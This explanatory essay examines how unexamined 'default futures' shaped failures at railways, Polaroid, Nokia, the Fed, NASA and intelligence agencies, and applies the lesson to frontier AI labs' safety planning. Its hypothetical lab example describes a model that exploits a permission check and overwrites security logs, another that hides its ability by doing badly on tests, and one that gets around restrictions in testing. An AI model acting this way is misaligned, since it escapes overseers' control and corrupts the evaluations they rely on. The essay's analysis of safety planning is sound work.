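# Default futures inside AI developers: how unexamined expectations shape safety planning, and what can expose them

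## What is a default future, and when does it become a blind spot?

A default future is the course of events that an organisation's plans take for granted, whether or not anyone there has stated it. Railways, oil companies and intelligence services have default futures because they commit money and people years before they can know how things will turn out. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems are in the same position. Several of them have published plans for keeping those systems safe, and each plan suits some courses of events better than others.

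Britain's railways are a simple example. In July 2022 the air temperature in Britain passed 40°C for the first time on record. Rails heated to slightly over 62°C and bent, and operators cancelled many trains and slowed others to 60 miles an hour. *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* (Lang and Ramírez, 2024) says that engineers had designed the track for a future in which the air got no hotter than 27°C. (British air passes 27°C in most summers, so the figure is probably the temperature to which engineers tuned the steel, not the maximum they expected.) The figure was no secret, but the belief behind it, that Britain's climate would carry on as before, went unexamined.

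### Two older names

Scenario planners, who help clients test their plans against several different futures, call something close to a default future the "official future". Peter Schwartz, who co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network, made the term familiar through his book *The Art of the Long View*. In *Planning for Multiple Futures* (2000), a review of the book, O'Keefe warned that people who presume one outcome never test their decisions against any other. The consultancy's guide, *What If?* by Scearce and Fulton (2004), defines the official future as the explicit statement of what a group implicitly expects to happen in the outside world, so an expectation becomes an official future only once somebody writes it down. In everyday use, the term more loosely means whatever future the leaders openly assume and budget for, such as next year's growth figure or the one competitor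 everybody watches.

Trudi Lang and Rafael Ramírez, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, use the newer term "ghost scenario" for the unexamined assumptions about the future that lie inside a current strategy. They find that each ghost scenario rests on a few trends that leaders project forward without asking whether those trends might change. They compare this oversight to the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces in profile, but never both at once. Executives who look hard at their strategy lose sight of the background it depends on. The analogy illustrates the problem more than it provides evidence for it. A ghost scenario is quite ordinary once someone spells it out. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, describes how interviews with senior managers at the Finnish food company Fazer produced a list of 15 assumptions,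 many of them about raw materials.

A default future includes both the official future and the ghost scenario. Roughly, the official future is what a chief executive would describe if asked about the next five years, and the ghost scenario is what she would not think to mention.

### Forecasts, baselines and the case for having a default

A default future is an expectation that people act on as though it were true and may never have put into words. A forecast, by contrast, is a statement about what will happen, ideally with a probability attached, that anyone can check later. A planning baseline is also stated, but planners choose it for convenience. For example, a finance department may budget at a fixed exchange rate all year without believing that the rate will hold.

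A default future can also underlie a forecast. In his talk *Scenario Planning for the Long-term*, Schwartz describes how nine men at IBM decided in 1980 whether the company should enter the personal computer business. They forecast that 241,683 machines would sell over five years, with sales peaking in 1983. The true figure was 25 million, about a hundred times as many. The forecast was explicit, but it rested on the belief that hardly anyone would want a second computer. Because of that belief, IBM took its chip from Intel and its operating system from Bill Gates. This is a speaker's anecdote, and Schwartz made his living from scenario work, but it shows the difference between a forecast and the default future beneath it.

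Putting a range around the forecast may not help. Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) reproduces a well-regarded oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand, with upper and lower bounds. By 1984, actual demand was far outside that range, which had allowed only for variations on the conditions the forecasters knew.

It is reasonable to have a default future, because nobody can prepare equally for everything. A railway engineer has to set the steel for some temperature, and rail that suits a much hotter country is more likely to crack in a British winter. Defaults are also usually right. Wack, who ran the planning group for the business environment at Royal Dutch/Shell during the 1970s, conceded that forecasts are reasonably accurate more often than not, because the world does not always change. He thought this was what made them dangerous. He cited Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank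 of Boston, who had tracked the best-known American economic forecasters since 1970. They did quite well for more than half of that time, and their large errors all came on four occasions, around recessions and turns in inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

An organisation that threw out its default future every year would do worse in most years than one that kept it. Organisations instead need a way to notice when their default is no longer accurate.

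### From default to blind spot

A default future becomes a blind spot when nobody in the organisation can state it, is responsible for it, or has decided what evidence would overturn it.

Shell's planning system shows how a default can go unstated. From 1965 the company planned six years ahead, the first year in detail and the next five in broader lines, covering everything from the oilfield to the petrol station. Wack wrote that managers had unconsciously built the system for a world of "more of the same". A planner working out the fourth year's tanker schedule had no reason to say that the oil market would stay as it was, because the planning method was built on that assumption.

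Ownership means that revising the assumption is part of somebody's job. Without an owner, an assumption can be common knowledge among engineers and still never reach the people who decide. Evidence matters because people can state a default and still cling to it. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the centre's director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership produced three futures in which commercial and international partners played a large part. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and preferred to assume that the centre would go on dominating the field. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the team's futures and wrote their own. Stating the default openly did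 not shift it that year, though the same account credits the exercise with later partnerships and a slow change of outlook.

### A small example from an AI company

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Labs typically publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do when a model has them. Examples of these abilities are helping a novice to make a biological weapon and breaking into computer networks unaided. For each ability, the lab sets a capability threshold, the level at which it must have stronger safeguards in place, such as tighter security around the model's files or filters on its answers. Labs also use models inside the company, which is called internal deployment. They use them to write code or run experiments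 before releasing them, and some of these models are never released.

Suppose a lab adopts this rule: before any public release, a team spends four weeks testing the new model for skill at cyberattack, and if the model reaches the threshold, the company holds the release until safeguards are ready. The rule is sensible, but it works only in a future where a model does no serious harm until outsiders can use it, its abilities on launch day are about what they were in the test, and the test measures what the testers think it measures. Nobody wrote these assumptions down, but the phrase "before any public release" and the four-week testing period imply them.

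The lab finishes a model in March and plans to release it in September. In the meantime, its engineers use the model to work on their own software and give it wide access to the company's servers. In May, during a long task, the model runs into a permission check, exploits a flaw in it and overwrites a set of security logs. No tester has looked at the model yet, because testing starts in August, as the rule allows.

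If asked about this, the release team would have said, correctly, that the rule covers releases. The head of infrastructure had never heard of the rule, and only an accident would have led anyone to reconsider it. Someone might have raised the question earlier if the company had written down in one line that it assumes internal use is low-risk, and that the head of security revisits this assumption whenever a model gains the power to change live systems.

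The May accident is a discontinuity, a change that nobody would have predicted by extending the recent trend. Earlier models had worked inside the company without trouble, and any harm had come from outside users, so the accident was a change in *where harm arises*. The bent rails were the same kind of surprise, at least for executives with the habit Lang and Ramírez describe of watching customers' preferences and treating the infrastructure as static background.

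There would instead have been a discontinuity *in speed* if a last round of training in early September had taken the model from well below the threshold to well above it. The testers would already have been measuring the ability, but it would have arrived sooner than the trend implied. IBM made this type of error, because people bought the product it had in mind but bought a hundred times as many as it expected.

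A discontinuity *in kind* is a change that existing measurements don't detect. For example, the model might have learned to recognise tests and deliberately do badly on them, so that a low score no longer meant low ability. Outside AI, the insurer AXA explored several futures in the Oxford programme, including one in which technology platforms absorbed stand-alone insurers. A company that tracks its market share against other insurers would see little sign of this change until late.

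The distinction is useful because each kind of discontinuity needs a different remedy. A lab worried about speed can test more often and leave wider margins. Frequent testing doesn't help if the test has stopped measuring the ability, and even a perfect test doesn't help if the trouble starts in a part of the company where nobody runs it. Real events often mix the three kinds. Whether something counts as a discontinuity also depends on which trend one extends. Steady doubling would shock someone who expected equal steps each year, but not someone who had plotted it on a logarithmic scale.

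### Two cautions about case histories

Much of the writing on default futures starts from cases in which one failed. These cases are useful, but they mislead in two ways.

One is hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave the classic demonstration in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). In the first of its three experiments, Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. They then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to four possible outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, a final sentence reported a different outcome as the true one,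 so three of those groups read something false.

English-speaking students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who read that the British had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, across four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher average probability when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it on average, and the odds tended to multiply most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand. The reported outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. On a seven-point scale of relevance, Hebrew-speaking students told of a British victory gave the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average of 5.78, compared with 4.11 among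 those told of a Gurka victory.

Some of this could be ordinary learning, since an outcome is evidence about the forces that produced it. The other two experiments weaken that explanation, because the students in them could not set aside what they knew when the task required it. Fischhoff asked 80 new students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely on average. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

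The size of hindsight bias is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The third entry, a failed replication from 2024, is so similar to the Brazilian study in title and wording that the two may share data. The bias is a real hazard, but its size seems to vary a good deal with the setting.

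Anyone reading about a corporate or intelligence failure should trust what people wrote before the event over what they remember afterwards. Fischhoff reports a further study, with Ruth Beyth, in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Remembering the past this way makes it seem less surprising, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the original paper, warns that a "surprise-full future" could follow.

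The other problem is selection on failure, because researchers seldom study organisations whose default future came true. If the commercial space companies had all gone bankrupt, the leaders at the Johnson Space Center would now look like sober judges of a fad, but researchers might never have written about them. Even the success stories are selected, since Lang and Ramírez, who teach scenario planning, chose AXA as an example of its benefits.

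Studying only the companies that failed can't show whether examining a default future helps. Suppose 200 companies each have an unexamined default future, and over ten years events depart badly from what 20 of them expected. Researchers write up those 20 failures and find an unexamined assumption in every one, but they would have found one in the other 180 companies too. Suppose also that 50 other companies did examine their assumptions, and 5 of them failed in the same way. The failure rate is 10% in both groups, so the examination made no difference. Researchers could not learn this from the 20 case histories without comparing them with the companies nobody wrote about.

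## How do companies settle on one expected future?

A detailed case history of failure can show how a group came to share a default future, though not how often default futures do harm. Lang and Ramírez blame the way companies are organised as well as the habits of executives, but they say little about how a company's organisation leads people to expect the same future. Researchers who studied Polaroid, Nokia, the US Federal Reserve and NASA each found a different part of the answer. In all four organisations, somebody already had information that could have changed the plan.

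### Beliefs about what makes money

Polaroid sold instant cameras and the film for them. From the late 1940s to the late 1970s, its sales grew by 23% a year and its profits by 17%, according to Davies's MIT lecture slides, *Technology & Strategy*. The profit came from film. People at Polaroid compared the business to selling razors so that customers would keep buying blades, and one said that in photography "all the money is in the software", meaning the film.

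In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) used interviews and company records to study Polaroid during the shift from film to digital photography. Polaroid's engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but the company did not sell one until 1996, when dozens of other firms already had digital cameras on the market. Polaroid's decline ended in bankruptcy in 2001, according to an article from Cambridge Judge Business School.

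Senior managers thought that long-term research led to great products and that great products created their own demand, so they funded the digital research that produced the camera without asking who would buy it. They also thought that money came from consumables. They knew about the technology because they had funded it, but a digital camera uses no film, so they could not see a business in it and kept it off the market.

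Some invented figures show why this looked reasonable. Suppose Polaroid sells an instant camera at no profit, and its owner then buys ten packs of film a year at a profit of $5 each. Over five years that customer brings in $250, so a digital camera that earns $60 once looks like a poor product. The comparison is sound if the customer would otherwise have bought the instant camera, but if they would have bought a rival's digital camera, Polaroid is choosing between $60 and nothing. The default future here is that people will go on buying film, and the $250 depends on it.

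A researcher who visited Polaroid in 1975 would probably have listed the belief in film among the reasons for three decades of growth.

### Fear between ranks

At the end of 2007, half of all smartphones sold in the world were Nokias. By 2010 the company's share had fallen to 34%, and in 2013 Microsoft acquired its phone businesses. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) argue that a belief like Polaroid's, which would have led Nokia's leaders to miss the importance of the iPhone, is not enough to explain the decline. They conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts between November 2012 and February 2014, averaging about 80 minutes each, and compared the answers with internal reports and emails from the period.

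Nokia's top managers had fairly accurate specifications of the iPhone about a year before its launch. When a middle manager pointed out that Nokia had no touch screens in development, the chief executive forwarded the message to his subordinates with the words "Please take action on this." A colleague recalled that the chief executive discussed the touch screen at every meeting of the executive group. Another top manager said that his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone ran on an operating system Apple had spent decades developing for its computers.

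Nokia's top managers did not know how badly their own software was going, though many middle managers did. Symbian, the operating system on most of Nokia's smartphones, was old and hard to work with, and programmers kept adding piecemeal changes for each of the 40 to 50 product programmes that ran every year. Deadlines for new versions were often impossible to meet, and the people responsible often knew this when they agreed to them.

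Managers agreed because they were afraid. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues and an executive who pounded a table until the fruit flew off it. Many of them lived in Finland, where no other employer offered comparable work or standing. One software manager lost some of his responsibilities after telling his superiors that their demands weren't feasible, because somebody else always promised to meet those demands. Other managers learned to wait for another unit to admit a delay first. One manager described a supervisor who had staff move the points on a chart to make progress look better.

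Top managers did not pass bad news down either, because they feared for their quarterly results. One explained that he could not publicly call Symbian no good because its sales would suffer. Executives played down the iPhone in public, and many middle managers believed them. These managers thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile connection of the time. They also compared rivals' current phones with the ones Nokia planned to make next.

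The top managers understood the threat and the middle managers understood the software, yet the company's plans assumed that Symbian would soon catch up. One top manager explained why this expectation lasted. Phones came out one or two years late, but people always talked about them as one or two months from completion. Managers who expect a product to be ready in two months won't start a six-month repair. When Nokia launched the N97 in 2009 as its answer to the iPhone, the phone barely worked, and a top manager said this came as a surprise.

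The interviews took place two years or more after the events, and managers who had kept quiet had a reason to blame a frightening boss. To check their accounts, Vuori and Huy found people's private notes from 2005 to 2007 that mentioned fear, and a 2007 Finnish news report with a headline about fear driving Nokia's staff to join unions. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 managers who had worked there and invited disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main points. The views of the other 294 are unknown.

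Fear can't be the whole cause, because Steve Jobs frightened Apple's managers too. Vuori and Huy think the difference is that Jobs worked closely enough on the iPhone to notice when someone was misleading him, whereas Nokia's top managers admitted that they had no real software expertise. The pattern at Nokia wasn't permanent. *Regulating Top Managers’ Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) describes how other groups in the company helped its leaders contain their first reactions to unwelcome options as Nokia moved out of phones and into network equipment.

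### A shared professional framework

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. Its staff keep transcripts of its meetings, so researchers can read what members said before they knew what would happen. By 16 September 2008, the worst financial crisis since the 1930s was under way, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed the day before. The committee voted unanimously that day to leave its main interest rate at 2%.

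In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) tried to explain why the Federal Open Market Committee was so slow to recognise the 2008 financial crisis. An earlier working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, describes how they applied topic modelling, a statistical technique for finding groups of words that tend to occur together, to the committee's transcripts from 2000 to 2008 and supported the results with a close reading. The language of macroeconomics dominated the meetings throughout. Members discussed parts of the problem but did not connect them.

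Lenders made mortgages to people who could not repay them, and banks packaged those mortgages into securities and sold them. When borrowers defaulted, institutions far from the housing market took losses, and nobody could tell which of them were still sound. Macroeconomics, as most central bankers then used it, dealt with growth, inflation and unemployment, and explained little about what happened inside banks. A committee member using that framework could treat a fall in house prices as a modest drag on consumer spending. Fligstein and colleagues add that members generally interpreted discomforting facts in a positive light and treated anomalies as marginal or normal.

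Still, Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts* counts five people who broadly understood the situation, among them William Dudley, who briefed the committee on financial markets, and Janet Yellen, then head of the San Francisco Fed. Yellen had been a macroeconomist her whole career, so the framework can't have made the crisis inconceivable, though it may have made it harder to see.

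Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) give a different account of the Fed in *What Were They Thinking*. They find that its leading idea before the crisis was that it could limit the damage after a financial shock, and that its routines sustained this idea and kept attention away from warnings. In an article for VoxEU, they cite public warnings from the investor Warren Buffett in 2003 and the economist Raghuram Rajan in 2005.

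The two accounts overlap, but they imply different remedies. If nobody could connect mortgages to banks to the wider economy, a few more specialists in bank securities might have helped. But if the committee was confident it could repair the damage afterwards, it could have heard specialists explain the whole chain, agreed with them, and still done nothing.

Transcripts don't rely on memory, but hindsight bias can still affect how researchers read them, because the researchers already know which topics should have been discussed together.

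### Deviations that do no harm

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these rings, though the design did not allow for such damage.

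*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), sociologist Diane Vaughan's historical study of NASA's documents, explains how NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings. After a flight with damage, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty used as an extra sealant. The shuttle returned safely from its next flight, so the fix appeared to work. People at NASA gradually came to treat some ring damage as an acceptable risk, and the next damaged ring was then within the range they expected. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

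The day before Challenger's launch, Allan McDonald of Thiokol heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) by morning. In *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, he tells Retro Report that he was "really worried" about whether the seals would work in such cold. That evening, 34 people in three locations joined a conference call, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch until then. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's own managers withdrew the advice.

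The engineers had better evidence than they presented. That evening they discussed the flights on which the rings were damaged, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission on the accident later looked at all the flights, including those without damage. The rings had shown damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Anybody on the call could have asked for that comparison. But NASA had come to treat the shuttle as safe to fly unless someone could show otherwise, so the engineers had to prove the danger overnight.

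A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. *Challenger*'s last flight was the 25th shuttle launch. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches before it would have been about 38% (0.96^24). The safe launches were compatible with a level of risk that nobody at NASA would have accepted. They also gave no information about launching in far colder weather than ever before, as *Challenger* did that day.

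The official commission and much of the press concluded that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch. Vaughan argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake but not misconduct. If the managers did knowingly gamble, the case has little to do with default futures, because they would have foreseen the other outcome and accepted the risk. Her evidence is strong for the years before the launch, when the engineers themselves repeatedly signed off on the O-ring damage as acceptable. It is harder to establish what the managers were thinking the night before the launch. The tight schedule may have influenced how they read an ambiguous chart without anyone choosing to break a rule.

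### Did they see it and stay anyway?

Economists have a simpler explanation for some of these failures. A company can see a change coming, work out that the new business will be less profitable than the old one, and decide to keep the old one for as long as it lasts. When the company eventually collapses, it looks as if it failed to foresee the change, even though it followed the best plan available. For example, if film would earn good profits for another fifteen years and digital cameras would soon sell at almost no margin, a film company's shareholders might do best by collecting the profits and then closing the factory.

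Kodak is a poor example of a company that failed to see digital photography coming, though it is the usual one. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, examined half a century of its decisions through organisation charts, executives' speeches, the staff newspaper, technical reports and other records, and found "limited evidence of inertia". From the 1980s onwards Kodak had separate business units for digital technology. It also sold several digital products and bought companies with promising imaging technologies. Kodak clearly saw the change, and its spending is also evidence against the idea that it chose to stay with film. It looks more like a company that tried to change and failed, an explanation people often overlook.

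Documents from the time can help to separate these explanations. Managers who rationally decided to stay in the old business should have an estimate of when it will end and a plan for that date, while those with an unexamined default will have budgets that assume it continues. Surprise is another clue, because managers who knowingly accept an inferior product expect it to be inferior. Nokia's top managers had a sensible commercial reason to defend Symbian in public while they developed its replacement, but their astonishment at the N97 suggests that they hadn't knowingly accepted an inferior product.

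At Polaroid, a belief about profit delayed the digital camera. Managers were right that film was far more profitable than cameras, and it is unclear whether the delay caused the bankruptcy, because nobody can know whether an earlier digital camera would have saved the company.

### What could carry over to a frontier lab

Applying these cases to frontier labs is a matter of inference. It relies on similar circumstances, and not on evidence from inside a lab.

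Labs have invested heavily in one method, training large neural networks with more and more computing power. Suppose a team proposes a different kind of model that is slower to build but easier to check. Managers would compare it with the expected earnings of the next large model. In estimating those earnings, they would assume that the current method will keep working and that safeguards will keep up with it. Polaroid's managers made the same comparison with film.

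Labs may also hire people who share a belief, for instance that very capable AI will arrive soon. These employees would probably be quicker than outsiders to take rapid progress seriously. But they might be slower to connect events that they are used to thinking about separately, as the Fed's committee was. A machine-learning researcher has better tools for thinking about a model's test scores than about what happens when thousands of companies connect the same model to their payment systems.

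A release date could have the same effect that deadlines had at Nokia, if the people who test a model believe they will lose influence by reporting a problem. Two of the conditions that made things worse at Nokia seem weaker in an AI lab, because many of the leaders have technical backgrounds and a skilled AI researcher can easily find another job. Even so, an employee has a strong reason not to cause trouble if they hold shares that they can't sell yet and that will be worth a fortune if the company does well. An employee who has already sold their shares may speak more freely. At Nokia, one of the few people who confronted top managers directly was an engineer who had earned millions of euros, although the managers sidelined him for it.

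The normalisation of deviance can result from just a series of small problems that do no damage. For example, a model might get around a restriction during a test, and the team might fix that gap and carry on. After ten such incidents, an eleventh would seem routine. This record would be even weaker evidence of safety than NASA's shuttle record, because each new model differs from the last far more than one shuttle flight differed from another.

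A lab might also see a danger clearly and carry on because it expects to lose its customers to a competitor if it stops. Much of the harm could then fall on people who had no say, whereas a film company's shareholders and employees bear most of the loss when it makes that kind of choice. Methods for exposing hidden assumptions would help little if a lab did this, since everyone involved would already know what they were assuming.

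## What did inquiries into intelligence surprises find?

Intelligence services usually leave better records of their default futures than companies do. Analysts write down what they expect and how sure they are, and after a disaster a government may open those papers to investigators. The Robb-Silberman commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to explain the errors about Iraq's weapons, saw every document behind the agencies' judgments and interviewed hundreds of officials. But inquiries begin after the outcome is known, so they all risk hindsight bias. The commissioners called hindsight "an occupational hazard" in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of their 2005 report.

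### Pearl Harbor: warnings among noise

Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. American codebreakers could already read Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials in Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves correctly. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) set out to explain how a government with so many warnings could be so unprepared.

Wohlstetter distinguished signals from noise. A signal is evidence that points to what an adversary is about to do, and noise is evidence that is irrelevant or points somewhere else. For example, U.S. codebreakers intercepted a Japanese request for the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. Japan was also asking its agents about ships in several other ports, so the request was a less obvious signal in 1941 than it seems now. She concluded that the U.S. government had the relevant materials but missed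 the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones".

Officials expected Japan to attack, but not in Hawaii. They accurately listed the likely British and Dutch targets in Southeast Asia and thought the attack might come on 30 November or 7 December. Wohlstetter distinguished having a signal in the files from recognising it as a warning, and recognising a warning from acting on it. In Hawaii, earlier alerts had come to nothing and tired the forces there. Senior officers believed that radar stations and patrol planes were keeping watch when mostly they were not.

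In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling calls Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder", according to the excerpts in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). In another passage, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, he locates the danger in "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of worrying about a few dangers because they are familiar. This differs slightly from Wohlstetter's diagnosis, which emphasized noise. Better sorting would help with noise, but people sort evidence by what they expect. A clerk who thought Hawaii was safe would have thrown out the important messages, however efficiently he sorted them.

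### 1973: a belief with two conditions

Egypt and Syria took the Israeli army by surprise when they attacked on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The cabinet set up an inquiry under the president of the Supreme Court, Shimon Agranat. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) blamed military intelligence for its "obdurate adherence" to a default future explicit enough that Israelis had a name for it, "the conception". According to the conception, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

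The two conditions meant that an analyst could predict whether either Egypt or Syria would attack by counting Egyptian aircraft. Egypt had too few, so the analyst would conclude that neither country would attack and have little use for reports of tanks near the Suez Canal. But Egypt's generals had found a plan that didn't need more aircraft. They meant to seize a strip of land just across the canal, where their anti-aircraft missiles could hold off the Israeli air force. The commission judged that the conception had in practice become obsolete.

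By early October the forces along the two fronts were larger than ever before. Analysts explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise, like others Egypt had held. They began to lose confidence on 5 October, but their summary still gave war a "low probability", and even a "lower than low" one. At about 4:30 the next morning the director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, reported that war would begin at 18:00, but it began at about 14:00.

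Zeira's promise that he would always give the army enough warning to call up its reservists in good order may have done as much damage as the mistaken forecast. Israel relies on reservists, who need time to mobilise, but because of the promise the army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular troops alone. The promise was a load-bearing assumption, one whose failure forces a large change of plan, and the commission found no grounds for it. The forecast would have done less damage if the army had prepared for it to be wrong.

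Only the military's Intelligence Branch evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister all received the same estimate. Zeira had been in his post for a year and had inherited the conception. His head of research, Arye Shalev, testified that he reassessed it from time to time, but the commission found that his evaluations never departed from it. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes an intelligence officer whose superiors reprimanded him for warning, just before the war, that Syria would attack. The commission recommended that Zeira, Shalev and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lose their posts.

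Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, argued that the commission's members to some extent separated signals from noise more sharply than anyone could have before the war. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* questions whether the conception explains the surprise at all, and points out that planners need working assumptions. Egypt also kept its secret well. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know two days before the war that their country was about to attack, so most of them could have sincerely told a spy that they were going on an exercise.

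### Iraq: a threat that did not exist

A default future can also include a danger that doesn't exist. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that all of these judgments were wrong.

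The agencies had earlier made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Saddam Hussein's government had hidden a far more advanced programme than they had imagined, and the WMD Commission found that this discovery influenced their assessments for years. Analysts supposed that Saddam, who had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before, was still hiding weapons. The commissioners thought this was a reasonable hypothesis, but that over time it "hardened into a presumption". Analysts came to want proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

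This affected how analysts weighed the evidence about high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying. Most of the agencies decided that the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story" and counted it in favour of centrifuges. Iraq would have said the same thing whether it was building centrifuges or rockets, so the statement was almost no evidence either way. The match with the rocket tubes was much likelier if Iraq was making rockets, but analysts effectively set it aside.

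Virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapon plants came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the reports fitted what they already believed. People inside the agencies had serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell.

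The official inquiries agreed on most of the facts but differed somewhat on the diagnosis. In its July 2004 report, whose main conclusions OnTheIssues reprints, the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed a "collective presumption", which it called groupthink, and said the agencies had not used their formal procedures for challenging assumptions. Senator Rockefeller, in *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004), said that the agencies "never questioned the assumption" that Iraq had the weapons. The Robb-Silberman commissioners criticized the belief itself less harshly. They mostly faulted the agencies for accepting weak evidence and not telling leaders how weak it was. They found no sign that political pressure had altered the estimates, but they relied partly on the analysts' own word for this.

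The political scientist Robert Jervis was even more sympathetic in his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*. He argued that the agencies' view was more plausible than the alternatives, given Saddam's record, and that better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have changed their conclusion. If he is right, questioning a default future may not reveal the right one. Lower confidence could still have mattered, because a president might go to war over a danger that is 95% likely but hesitate over one that is 60% likely.

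### 7 October 2023: a plan already in hand

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the militant group that had governed Gaza since 2007, broke into southern Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The Israeli military published summaries of its own inquiries in February 2025. The inquiries found that the military had assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack*, 2025).

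The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* lists several other beliefs that supported this one: rockets were the main threat from Gaza, intelligence would give early warning of any attack, and the high-tech border fence would stop any attackers. Israel had built the fence to handle riots and small infiltrations, not an invasion, but commanders trusted it enough to reduce the number of troops behind it. They also thought that the 2021 war had deterred Hamas and wrecked much of its tunnel network. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military believed it had destroyed 100 km of tunnels but had destroyed only 25 km out of 500. As in 1973, the army had relied on early warning in place of troops at the border. The inquiries found that over the years nobody had seriously tried to ask "Where are we wrong?"

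Israeli intelligence obtained an outline of Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack in 2018 and a much more detailed version in 2022. It called the plan "Jericho Wall". Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described a force Hamas hoped to build one day. The worst case the army's Southern Command had prepared for was a surprise attack by several dozen men at six to eight points, far smaller than the attack in the plan. In November 2022 the command gave a large above-ground assault one page in a document of about 60, and called it a "raid". Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, did not learn of the plan until after the attack. Some officers who read the 2022 version never heard about the 2018 one, so they could not see that Hamas had been working on the idea for years.

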